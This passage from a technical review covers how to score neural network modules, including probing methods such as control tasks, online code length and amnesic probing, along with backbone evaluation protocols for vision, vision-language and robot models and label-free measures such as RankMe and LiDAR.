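For example, 1,000 labels from two classes might be sent in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits. With layer A's features, the probe might give each correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, for a total of 100 + 300 × 0.152 + 600 × 0.074, or about 190 bits. With layer B's features, it might reach only 0.6 in the second block but the same 0.95 in the third, for a total of 100 + 300 × 0.737 + 600 × 0.074, or about 365 bits. The final probe is equally good for both layers, but layer A takes about half as many bits because its probe needed fewer examples to learn.

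Voita and Titov also used a second code, which counts the cost of describing the probe's weights, and the two codes gave similar results. They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's vector for the word before any context:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
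| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Accuracy produced this wrong ranking with 8 of 10 probe designs, while code length produced the right one with all 10. The random seed also changed which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, whereas code length consistently ranked layer 1 ahead.

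The method also separates trained features from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, accuracy was 97.8% on a trained layer and 95.7% on one with random weights. The online code was 192 kbits for the trained layer and 294 kbits for the random one.

Selectivity and code length can still rank layers differently. In ELMo, selectivity was higher on the second layer, but the code for the real tags was shorter on the first. Selectivity falls when a layer makes word identity easy to read, while the code for the real tags gets shorter with anything that helps a probe learn them. Code length seems more relevant for someone attaching a new head to a module, since the head can also use word identity.

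### No layer holds more information than the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the idea of restraining probes at all. If probing is meant to measure how much information a representation R carries about a label T, the quantity to estimate is their mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the features. A probe's expected loss on new data is at least H(T | R), so subtracting this loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the features carry about the label. The best available probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, extracting the information is the same as learning the task. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorising, which is part of knowing a language.

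Their next step is more damaging. A layer computes its features from the input S and nothing else, so the data-processing inequality applies:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Processing an input can lose information about the label but never create it. If every layer gives each input its own distinct features, a sufficiently powerful probe could recover the input from them. Every layer then holds exactly as much information about the label as the original sentence, and a perfect probe would perform equally well on each one.

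The ResNet-50 results fit this argument. The pixels contain all the information the network receives about the photograph, yet a linear probe on them is wrong 99% of the time. The error falls to 31% at block 16 because the information has become more accessible to a linear probe. Accessibility matters for a module because the layers after it have limited capacity and training.

The practical results of Pimentel and colleagues also depended on how accessible the information was. They trained strong probes on multilingual BERT, a language model from 2018, and on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's features gave higher estimates of part-of-speech information than fastText's in only 5 of 11 languages. In Basque the estimated gain from context was −2.0%, although in theory the true gain cannot be negative. The probes had too little data to extract all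 the information, so estimates meant to measure only the amount of information partly measured how easy it was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work define this ease properly, and code length is one candidate.

How easily information can be extracted also depends on the kind of probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that control tasks check only positive findings, and adds a threshold for when a probe's failure is meaningful.

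### Information that the network does not use

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that later layers use the property it predicts. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing it from the features and measuring how the network's output changed. They trained a linear classifier W to predict the property, then projected the features onto the directions that W ignores, using a matrix P for which WP = 0. They repeated this with new classifiers until none could do better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

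They applied this to BERT's final features. BERT's task was to identify words it could see in the sentence, and it got 94% right with those features intact.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, basic | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
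| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the most common label, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

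The largest effects in the table are the least trustworthy. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, so almost nothing else could have survived. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer reran three of the tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, along the difference between that class's average features and those of the rest. Removing grammatical relations now took 41 directions, and the network still got 79.5% of words right, compared with 94.0% after random removal. With LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, it got 86.8% right. The network does use grammatical relations, but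 removing them lowers accuracy by about 7 to 15 points rather than 87.

The finding about phrase boundaries is safer because it required removing only 36 and 22 directions, but it applies to BERT's last layer. In a variant where BERT had to guess hidden words, removing information about where phrases start did the most harm in layers 5 and 7. BERT may already have used this information before the last layer.

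Later layers can also rebuild a removed property from what remains, because removal erases only linear information. When Elazar and colleagues removed basic parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on the layers after it came within 5.7 to 12.7 points of their normal accuracy. A small effect on the output may therefore mean that later layers rebuilt the property, not that the network doesn't use it.

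### Finding where a vision-language model loses information

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, used probes to find out which module limits a vision-language model. They tested seven models released between 2021 and 2024. In the four that have a language model, they trained linear probes at three places: the output of the vision encoder, the output of the projector, and the output of the language model. At each place they averaged the vectors into one per image. They also scored the model's written answers to multiple-choice questions. The results for LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-weight language model were:

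| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Counting 1 to 4 objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

For dog breeds, accuracy drops about 3 points at the projector and another 63 at the language model. This looks like the downstream bottleneck described earlier. A larger language model helped, but LLaVA-NEXT, a related model, still answered only 49.4% of the breed questions correctly with 34 billion weights, while the probe on its projector scored 86.9%. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the drop to the joint training of the projector and language model. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds,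 which makes this plausible, but the team did not test it by adding more breed examples.

Probing the language model's output helps to show whether a wrong written answer comes from losing the information or from failing to express it. On common objects, InstructBLIP's written answers were 70.0% correct, but a probe on its language model's output scored 95.0%. The information was still present in the output, but the model failed to put it into words. For LLaVA-1.5 on dog breeds, the probe on the output also failed, which suggests that the information had been lost.

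A low score from a linear probe on averaged vectors does not prove that information about the breed was lost, because it could remain in a few of the vectors and disappear in the average. The probes also had an advantage over the written answers, since they were trained on labelled pictures of the same breeds.

The control in this study is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's. For LLaVA-NEXT, Chandhok and colleagues shuffled the labels among the images. Subtracting the control scores for dog breeds leaves 85.7 points at the encoder, 81.1 at the projector and 32.6 at the language model, so the order stays the same. But test images don't recur in the training set as words do, so memorised labels don't help and accuracy stays near chance however powerful the probe is. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports the same pattern on a two-way task, where control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2% and the real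 probes almost 100%. Shuffling confirms the level of chance and can reveal leaks between training and test data, but it can't show how much of the task the probe learned by itself. The comparison between modules is better evidence, because the same kind of probe was trained on the same labels at each module.

In the last row of the table, the probe missed information about spatial arrangement that was present in the vision encoder's features. Chandhok and colleagues conclude instead that the encoder loses this information. But the 13-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.0% of these questions correctly, while the probe on its projector scored 49.0%. A language model without the image scored 25.6%, where guessing gives 25%, so the extra information must have come through the projector. By the data-processing inequality, it was already in the encoder's features.

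The probe's design may explain why. It received the averaged image features without the question, so its input did not specify whether to locate the dog relative to the cat or the reverse. A probe that could only distinguish horizontal from vertical arrangements would score about 50%, and the encoder probes of all the models scored between 47.0% and 50.5%.

### What a probe score says about training maturity

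A probe score measures what a simple classifier can extract from a module's features at one checkpoint. It can be misleading in several ways about whether more training would improve the module.

A small classifier's accuracy can reach its ceiling long before the network finishes training. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tested linear probes for 164 concepts in a language model. Their median accuracy was 65.3% before training, 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint and 99.9% at the end, so accuracy couldn't be used to put the model's 61 checkpoints in order. The probes' margin, which measures how far apart they place the two sides of a concept, did change, but not in one direction. It rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8.

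Probe accuracy can fall as part of normal training. In *Hypernym Bias* (2025), probes on the first layers of a vision transformer, an image network built on self-attention, were more accurate early in training than at the end. The paper attributes this to the network removing excess information from the vector it uses for classification. Accuracy still increased towards the output, but someone who tracked only the first layers might conclude that training was damaging them.

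A score that barely changes during training is also ambiguous. In *Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning*, Ho (2022) trained a small digit classifier for 15 epochs and measured how well each layer separated the classes, using the error rate when each image is given its nearest neighbour's label. Separation hardly changed in the first layers but improved substantially in the last ones. The first layers may have finished learning early, received too weak a training signal, or had little to learn, as with pooling layers, which have no weights.

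A probe that predicts the network's own answer may add little information to the network's final score. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) trained probes to predict the correct answer letter from the internal vectors of five variants of a vision-language model. At one position, probe accuracy correlated with the benchmark score at 0.98. Five variants is a small sample, but a developer who already had the benchmark scores would have learned almost nothing more from this probe about how the variants ranked.

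There is also a mathematical reason why a linear probe cannot measure room for improvement. If an invertible matrix R changes the features from h to Rh, a probe with weights WR⁻¹ gives exactly the same predictions as before:

(WR⁻¹)(Rh) + b = Wh + b

The best possible probe therefore has the same accuracy on both sets of features, so bad scaling does not distort its accuracy the way it distorts cosine similarity. But the two small networks in the previous section also have the same best probe accuracy, although they respond very differently to further training.

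## How should a backbone be scored on its own?

Every way of scoring a backbone adds some kind of head, because there are no correct features to compare the backbone's output against. The choice of head can change which backbone scores best, and so can the decision to freeze the backbone or train it further. The most reliable score therefore comes from a head and a training procedure close to those of the system that will use the backbone. Tests that need less compute are still useful for narrower questions.

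### Five protocols

The protocol that needs the least compute is nearest neighbours, which involves no training. The evaluator runs labelled images through the frozen backbone and stores their features. A new image then gets the most common label among the k stored images whose features are closest to its own. This works only if images of the same class have features that lie close together. Distance also depends on the scale of each feature. Suppose a new image has the features (0, 1), a stored cat has (1, 1) and a stored dog has (0, −1). The cat is the nearest neighbour, because its distance is 1 and the dog's is 2. If we multiply the first feature by 100, the cat moves to (100, 1) and the dog becomes the nearest neighbour. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes this problem.

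A linear head is the linear probe of the previous section, usually trained on the ImageNet classes. It can adjust to rescaled features, but it can only separate classes with flat boundaries. With a vision transformer, the evaluator must also choose whether to give the head the average of the patch vectors or the CLS token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) trains a linear head on each and reports the better result.

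An attention-based head learns which patches to use. In its simplest form, it has a learned vector q and combines the patch vectors h₁, …, h_P into

z = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

and a linear classifier then reads z. If q is zero, all the weights are equal and z is the plain average. This head suits backbones trained to fill in hidden parts of images, because such training leaves the information spread over the patches, as *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) explains.

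Larger attention-based heads can do more of the task's computation themselves. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) therefore gives every video encoder the same two-layer head (15.9 million weights, about 5% of the encoder's size), so that differences in head capacity cannot explain the ranking. The same head may still suit one encoder's features better than another's.

Full fine-tuning adds a new linear classifier and trains the backbone along with it. The features change during this training, so the result measures how good the backbone is as a starting point. Few-shot fine-tuning does the same with only 1% or 10% of the labels.

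In a controlled swap, the evaluator puts each backbone into the same larger system, trains that system the same way, and compares the final scores. This method is the closest to real use and usually takes the most compute.

### How far the rankings agree

Researchers have disagreed about whether a backbone's score with a linear head predicts its score after fine-tuning. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) found a roughly linear relation between the two scores across ResNet variants. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that the 2022 paper introducing masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden image patches, argued that the two were uncorrelated.

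Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) measured how much rankings of 26 backbones disagree in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*. All the backbones were trained on ImageNet images by self-supervision, meaning that the training targets came from the images rather than from human labels. The team ranked them on ImageNet by nearest neighbours, a linear head, and fine-tuning on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labels, then ranked them again on eleven other datasets. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

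Once the features were normalised, nearest neighbours and the linear head gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.99. Full fine-tuning agreed least with the other protocols, with an average correlation of 0.79. That is still substantial agreement, so calling it "uncorrelated" was too strong. On datasets with new categories, the nearest-neighbour ranking had a correlation of only 0.62 with the ImageNet ranking from full fine-tuning, compared with 0.96 for the ImageNet ranking from nearest neighbours and 0.95 for the one from the linear head.

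Fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet best predicted a backbone's accuracy after full fine-tuning on other datasets. Both frozen tests also predicted it better than full fine-tuning on ImageNet, which had a correlation of 0.73 for datasets with new categories and 0.61 for familiar categories in new styles, such as drawings. Marks and colleagues point out that most of the other datasets are much smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them takes about as few updates as fine-tuning on a tenth of ImageNet. Long training on a large dataset probably also hides differences between the backbones' starting weights. Several backbones reached nearly the same accuracy after full fine-tuning on ImageNet but differed clearly after fine-tuning on other data.

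Masked autoencoders and similar backbones gain more from fine-tuning than their linear scores suggest. The usual explanation is that their training produces good features that are not linearly separable. Marks and colleagues instead attribute the gap to architecture, because most of these backbones are vision transformers. Their collection included ResNet and transformer versions of two training methods, DINO and MoCo-v3, and for both methods the transformer did better at fine-tuning relative to its linear score. This is good evidence that architecture matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the training method, since neither DINO nor MoCo-v3 learns by reconstructing images as masked autoencoders do.

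### Better classification, worse local features

All of these scores measure classification, which needs one answer per image. Tasks such as segmentation, which labels every part of an image, depend on the features at individual positions. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a self-supervised vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights, reports that classification quality and the quality of these features moved in opposite directions during training.

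The researchers trained two linear heads at successive checkpoints. One used the CLS token to classify ImageNet pictures, and the other used the patch vectors to label objects in Pascal VOC images. The segmentation score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages over classes. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout training, but the segmentation score began to fall after about 200,000 updates and eventually dropped below its early level.

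To find out why, they computed the cosine similarity between one patch and all the others in the same image. After 200,000 updates, the similar patches formed a smooth, compact region. By 600,000, many irrelevant patches had become similar too. The patch vectors had also grown more similar to the CLS token, so they carried less information specific to their own positions.

The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier checkpoint of the same backbone as a reference. For an image with P patches, let X_S be the matrix of current patch vectors, each scaled to length 1, and X_G the same matrix from the reference checkpoint. The added loss is

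L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

which is the sum of squared differences between the two tables of patch similarities. It doesn't compare the features themselves. If training rotates all the patch vectors by the same matrix Q, then (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ and the loss stays the same. The backbone can therefore keep learning new features as long as the pattern of similarities remains.

The researchers added this loss only after a million updates, when the local features were already badly degraded. Segmentation and depth estimation improved within 10,000 further updates. In the table, "double resolution" means the reference checkpoint received larger images, which produced smoother features for the model being trained to copy.

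| Reference checkpoint | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k segmentation, mIoU | NYU depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| 200,000 updates | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| 200,000 updates, double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| 100,000 updates, double resolution | 87.9% | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Every repaired version has slightly lower ImageNet accuracy, so a evaluation based on that measure alone would have rejected the remedy. Using a reference checkpoint from a million steps gave worse results because its own patch similarities had already deteriorated, so the method depends on having saved an earlier one. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, uses the same method with a reference checkpoint from 200,000 steps.

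Local quality includes both how well a backbone's features match points between views and how well they preserve the appearance of each patch. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), a form of Gram anchoring based on a DINO checkpoint made a medium-sized transformer much better at matching but had small and mixed effects on appearance. In a larger transformer, it improved appearance in the deep layers without consistently improving matching.

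### Swapping the encoder of a vision-language model

ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how an encoder will perform inside a vision-language model. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) tested this by swapping encoders under controlled conditions to see whether state-space encoders could replace vision transformers. A state-space encoder passes a running summary along the rows and columns of an image instead of using self-attention.

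One study took 15 encoders trained on ImageNet labels at the same resolution and attached each to the same language model, Vicuna-7B, through a new two-layer connector. The encoders included VMamba, which is a pure state-space model, MambaVision, which mixes state-space layers with attention, and MaxViT, which mixes attention with convolutions. Each encoder stayed frozen and supplied 196 vectors per image, while the connector and language model trained on the same 665,000 examples in the same order. The study then scored the finished models on answering questions about images and on localisation (drawing a box around the object that a phrase describes).

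| Encoder | Weights | ImageNet accuracy | Question answering | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (transformer) | 22M | 78.8% | 57.3 | 17.8 |
| MaxViT-T | 31M | 83.4% | 58.8 | 15.8 |
| MaxViT-L | 212M | 84.9% | 57.3 | 10.8 |
| MambaVision-L2 | 242M | 85.3% | 56.9 | 31.2 |
| VMamba-T | 30M | 82.6% | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| VMamba-B | 80M | 83.9% | 61.4 | 27.9 |

MambaVision-L2 had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the 15 encoders but was among the weaker ones at question answering. Across all 15, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the overall score was only about 0.2. Within the MaxViT family, localisation got worse with every step up in size and accuracy.

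Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla tested whether the larger encoders had become too specialised in ImageNet pictures by training linear heads on other classification datasets. Some large encoders did transfer badly, but others transferred well and still made poor vision-language models. The researchers suggest that the larger encoders had specialised in classification itself and dropped information about position. They did not test this directly, but the *DINOv3* results make it plausible.

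The result of the swap also depended on the connector. In a second experiment, which used encoders further trained on object detection, the medium-sized transformer, ViTDet-B, scored 43.7 on localisation and the larger ViTDet-L only 13.1. When Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla gave ViTDet-L a connector with three layers instead of two, its score rose to 44.6. The frozen encoder had the same weights in both runs, so its features must have contained the information needed for localisation in both.

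A third layer barely helped the detection-trained VMamba-B, whose score rose from 15.0 to 16.2. Changing the input from 1333 by 800 pixels to 512 by 512 raised the score to 45.6. These failures show no clear pattern with model size, and each configuration seems to have been trained only once, with the same random seed. Unstable training could therefore explain some of the failures, and repeated runs would be needed to test this.

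### The same backbone with another head

Robot policies are a harder test of whether general ability carries over. Here the whole vision-language model acts as the backbone, because it turns images and instructions into features from which an action head computes movements. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, attached nine such models to the same small head, which adds less than 1% to the number of weights, and trained everything on robot data. They used three simulated benchmarks. Calvin counts how many of five consecutive tasks the robot completes, and the other two give success rates. Five of the nine are enough to show the pattern:

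| Backbone | Weights | Calvin | SimplerEnv | LIBERO Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7B | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1B | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9B | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3B | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8B | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |

KosMos-2 was the worst of the nine models on Calvin and the best on SimplerEnv. General question-answering ability correlated well with Calvin scores but had no apparent relation to scores on SimplerEnv or LIBERO Long. The SimplerEnv ranking is uncertain because each model had only 96 trials, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. LIBERO Long used 500 trials, so KosMos-2's 10-point lead over Qwen2.5-VL-7B there is more trustworthy. The measure of general ability was rough because the team averaged several benchmarks for the Qwen models but had to approximate the figures for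 PaliGemma and KosMos from those models' own tasks.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder, not the language component, is the main bottleneck. Freezing the encoder during robot training reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Calvin score from 4.06 to 2.82 and PaliGemma-1's from 3.51 to 0.50. Freezing the word embeddings, the table that converts words into vectors, made almost no difference. But that isn't a fair test of the language component, because its layers were still training in both cases.

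Their next experiment is better evidence. They first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot actions from real photographs, then built a robot policy from it with the encoder frozen. When the first stage updated only the language model, the policy succeeded in 28.0% of SimplerEnv trials, compared with 27.6% without that stage. When it also updated the encoder, success rose to 45.7%. So the encoder's original features lacked something useful for control, and its problem was not only that simulated images were unfamiliar. In Fu and colleagues' matching tasks, described earlier, the language model most needed training, so the weakest module seems to depend on the task.

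The weak relation between general ability and robot control may also result from the small head. *VLANeXt Family* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) started with a two-layer head that read a single vector from the backbone. Using a 12-layer head that read 16 vectors raised success on LIBERO Spatial from 30.2% to 64.4% with the same backbone. After further changes to how the system predicted actions, the paper compared backbones, and the more capable models scored higher. PaliGemma reached 69.8%, Qwen3-VL-2B 90.0% and Qwen3-VL-4B 95.8%. In *VLM4VLA*, PaliGemma-1 and Qwen3-VL-4B had been almost level on LIBERO Long, at 44.2% and 44.4%.

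Wu and colleagues suggest that a small head may be unable to exploit a stronger backbone, but leave this for later work. The two studies also used different parts of LIBERO, and *VLM4VLA* trained for 50,000 updates while the other study trained for 10,000. Some of the stronger models' advantage could come from learning faster.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FASTer*, kept the backbones and changed the action tokenizer, which converts continuous movements into a sequence of discrete codes for the model to predict. Average success on LIBERO with the older tokenizer, FAST, and with the new system was:

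| Backbone | FAST | FASTer |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 93.50% | 94.80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 91.30% | 95.45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 90.45% | 92.25% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 84.15% | 87.00% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 79.35% | 96.65% |

InternVL3.5-2B went from last place to first, while the other backbones stayed in nearly the same order. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.1 with InternVL and 0.8 without it. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the new tokenizer and a smaller part to predicting several codes at once. They think FAST did worse because its codes vary in length, which makes them harder for a model to learn. A developer who had tested only with FAST would have discarded the backbone that worked best with the newer method.

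### Frozen and fine-tuned scores

Freezing the backbone might seem to remove such complications, because the features then stay the same whatever the head does. Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Actions*, compared frozen and fully fine-tuned backbones with action heads of the same design and the same robot data. Their own model, NEO-VLA, has no separate vision encoder. A small convolutional layer passes image patches straight into the network that also processes the text. The figures are average success on LIBERO:

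| Backbone | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| NEO-VLA, 2B | 90.9% | 95.3% |

Fine-tuning reduced Gemma's lead over Qwen from 5.0 points to 0.2, and NEO-VLA's lead over Qwen from 11.4 to 4.5. The frozen test therefore exaggerates differences that training would mostly remove. In another run, Fan and colleagues trained only Qwen's vision encoder and the action head. Success reached 89.2%, achieving most of the gain from full fine-tuning. This fits the finding in *VLM4VLA* that the encoder needs to adapt, but Fan and colleagues did not try training only the language model, which might have worked as well.

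The gap between the two columns depends on which layers the action head uses, so it doesn't measure only the backbone's room for improvement. NEO-VLA's action head in the table takes features from 28 layers spread evenly over the network's 40. When it used the last 28 layers instead, the frozen score fell to 86.7%. With only the first 28 layers, and the later ones absent, the frozen score was 94.9%, slightly above the 94.6% after full fine-tuning.

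Qwen3-VL showed the same sensitivity. Connecting part of the action head directly to intermediate layers of the vision encoder cut the frozen score from 79.5% to 64.9%, but after full fine-tuning the two arrangements scored almost the same, at 90.9% and 90.8%. A low frozen score may therefore mean only that the head and the features are badly matched. Fan and colleagues also caution that the three backbones differ in capacity and earlier training, so NEO-VLA's advantage may not come from its lack of a vision encoder.

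### Which protocol for which question?

| Practical question | Suitable protocol |
|---|---|
| Will image search or clustering work with these features? | Nearest neighbours, with the normalisation that the application will use |
| Is a small head enough, with the backbone left as it is? | Linear head, or an attention-based head if the information is spread over patches |
| Which backbone is the best start for training on my own data? | Fine-tuning with a similar number of examples and updates |
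| Will it support segmentation, depth estimation or matching? | Separate tests of the patch features for each task |
| Which backbone should go into this particular system? | Controlled swap with the intended connector, head and training |
| Is longer training still improving the backbone? | The same heads at every checkpoint, for both whole images and patches |

The last row requires the head to read from the same place each time. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) instead fits the same kind of linear classifier to an encoder before multimodal training and to the image vectors at the end of the finished multimodal model, using 50 training images per class. This comparison helps judge the whole process, but a change in accuracy could come from the encoder, the later modules or both.

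Controlled swaps take too much compute for a long list of candidates, and *VLM4VLA* alone took more than 100 training and evaluation runs. A developer can shorten the list with frozen tests if they resemble the final task. For a vision-language model that has to locate objects, a test of the patch features makes more sense than ImageNet accuracy. The remaining candidates should then go through the full system with at least two different heads or connectors, because a single unsuitable head or connector put InternVL3.5-2B last and made ViTDet-L look unable to locate objects.

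## Can a module be scored without labels, from its activations or weights?

A module can be scored without labels, but only to a limited extent. Probes and frozen-backbone tests need labelled examples, which are scarce in many fields. Other methods use only a module's weights, or only its activations, which are the numbers it computes from ordinary inputs. These methods can help choose between training runs of the same kind and can expose some faults. But no score from them shows that a module is well trained in general, and sometimes the score improves while the network gets worse.

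### Counting the directions that features use

A backbone can fail by giving nearly the same features to every input. In a milder failure, dimensional collapse, the features still vary but only along a few directions. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, measure this with the effective rank. They run N inputs through the network and stack the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Z. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of Z give the extent of the features along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each one by their sum gives its share, and RankMe is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

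pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

RankMe(Z) = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

Four equal singular values have shares of 0.25 each, so the entropy is ln 4 and RankMe is 4.0. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.030 + 3 × 0.046 = 0.168, and RankMe is about 1.18. The ordinary rank, which counts every singular value above zero, is 4 in both cases.

Feature rank may be linked to accuracy because it limits the rank of a linear head's outputs. If the features have rank R, the outputs have rank at most R + 1, where the extra 1 comes from the head's constant term. A low rank therefore limits how well the head can fit targets with many classes. This argument gives no reason to prefer a higher rank once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

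On this argument, a high rank is necessary for good features but not sufficient. Pure noise spreads almost equally over all directions, so it would get nearly the highest possible RankMe score while containing no information about the input. Garrido and colleagues found some full-rank networks with poor accuracy. They also warn against using rank to compare networks trained with different methods, because rank is only one of several things that affect performance.

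### What α-ReQ and LiDAR add

α-ReQ describes how quickly the variation falls off from one direction to the next. It takes the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its main directions, and fits a power law to them in order of size:

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

With α = 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the largest, and with α = 2 it is a hundredth. A small α therefore means the features use many directions. Unlike RankMe, α does not grow with the number of features, which helps in comparing modules of different widths. But α is only meaningful if the eigenvalues follow a power law, and Garrido and colleagues found this assumption failed in their networks.

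They compared the two measures on 110 networks, trained with five self-supervised methods and tested on 11 datasets. These methods place a small temporary module after the backbone during training and discard it afterwards. RankMe uses the output of that temporary module on 25,600 images. For each training setting, such as the learning rate (the size of the updates), the team chose the run with the best label-free score and compared it with the run they would have chosen using ImageNet labels. The figures are the ImageNet accuracy of the chosen run for two of the methods, SimCLR and VICReg, with a linear head on the temporary module's output:

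| Setting to choose | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by α-ReQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, learning rate | 59.7% | 59.7% | 36.2% |
| VICReg, weight decay | 59.7% | 59.5% | 59.3% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 56.9% | 56.5% | 51.5% |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 56.9% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update, and the temperature is a constant in SimCLR's loss. RankMe made no serious mistakes here, while α-ReQ made two. On the backbone's features, which developers keep, RankMe's choices were also within half a point of those made with labels, on average. It was worse at predicting few-shot fine-tuning results. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, its choice of temperature for SimCLR gave 30.9% accuracy, compared with 34.6% for the best available setting.

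RankMe and α-ReQ treat all variation alike, whether it comes from the content of a picture or from noise. LiDAR is meant to separate the two. It makes several altered copies of each input and treats the copies of one input as a class. Then, as in linear discriminant analysis, it compares the variation between inputs with the variation among copies of the same input. Features that change at random from copy to copy score badly, even if they vary in every direction.

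The drawback is that the evaluator must decide which alterations should not matter. If the copies differ in colour, LiDAR gives higher scores to features that do not vary with colour, and those would be the wrong features for grading the ripeness of fruit.

### Choosing a layer in a language model

Label-free measures can also compare the layers of one network. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the layers of several language models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and the state-space model Mamba. They used 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, such as classifying, clustering and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

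The last layer can be well trained and still do worse at sorting texts by topic, because features that help predict the next word may be less useful for sorting. In image networks, the pattern depended on the training task. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in four vision transformers, including DINOv2, but peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image.

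Skean and colleagues then tested whether label-free measures could identify the good layers of Pythia-410M. They used seven measures, including effective rank and LiDAR. All seven were strongly related to the task scores. Three had the strongest relation:

- DiME compares real pairs of altered copies with random pairs.
- InfoNCE measures how well the features match two altered copies of the same text among many other texts.
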